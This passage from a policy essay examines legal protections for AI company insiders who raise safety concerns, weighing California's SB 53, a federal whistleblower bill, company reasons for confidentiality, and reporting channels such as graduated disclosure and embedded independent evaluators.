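She has little protection in California. If she expects something like the attack on Hugging Face, with no injuries and damage well below $1 billion, even a colleague on the safety team would not be protected for reporting it as a danger. If she fears an attack on hospitals that could injure hundreds of people, the colleague might be protected, but SB 53 gives no figure for how likely the harm must be, so a 3 percent chance may not be enough.

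Her best move may be to read the company's safety plan closely. SB 53 makes the largest developers follow the plans they publish. If the plan requires a test that the company has skipped, the run breaks the law, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities or to a manager. Detailed plans therefore protect staff better than vague ones do, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague.

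None of the American rules in the table would cover her if she posted her fears online or took them to METR on her own initiative. They also don't clearly cover the conversations at the centre of Korbak's case. She could resign and speak in general terms, as Coxon did. This gap in the law is probably one reason so many insiders have chosen to do that.

Protecting her would not stop the training run either. Under the federal bill, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. The run might be over by then. The law could restore her job, but someone with the power to delay the run would still have to act on her report.

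### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A precise account of how a monitor works helps anyone who wants to evade it, and a list of unrepaired security flaws helps attackers. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a rival that learned them could move faster, which most of these insiders very much want to avoid. Logs can also contain customers' private conversations. OpenAI said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company that expects leaks is likely to show sensitive results to fewer people, leaving fewer who could notice a problem.

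An insider can also be wrong. The engineer with the 3 percent estimate may not know that another team has already limited the agents' access to a few websites. If she publishes before learning this, the company may have to reveal its safeguards to correct her.

These reasons justify keeping details from the public. They are weaker reasons for keeping details from a regulator who is bound to secrecy, and they don't justify a promise never to criticise, because people can criticise without revealing secrets. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes Grassley's similar concern that severance and nondisclosure agreements deter lawful disclosures.

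Several kinds of reporting channel are meant to let insiders warn others while keeping secrets protected. An anonymous channel is the simplest, but it works badly in small teams. If only six people have seen a test result, a report about it narrows the suspects to six. A channel run by an outside body can help by combining reports from several people or companies before acting on them.

Graduated disclosure, which the Right to Warn signatories wanted and the EU has adopted, lets people go public once private routes have failed. Its deadlines need to be short enough that a public warning can still make a difference. Three months is reasonable for a fault in a product already on sale, but too long for a training run that starts in a few days.

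Placing independent evaluators inside the company may be the most useful arrangement, because they can examine the evidence without publishing it. Altman promised in September 2026 to give them more access. Their value depends on who chooses the questions and the records, and on whether staff can answer candidly. A written agreement could let the company black out specified secrets but not unwelcome findings, and could list what employees may tell the evaluator without asking permission. Such an agreement might not have settled the dispute between Korbak and OpenAI, but it would have given them written terms to refer to.
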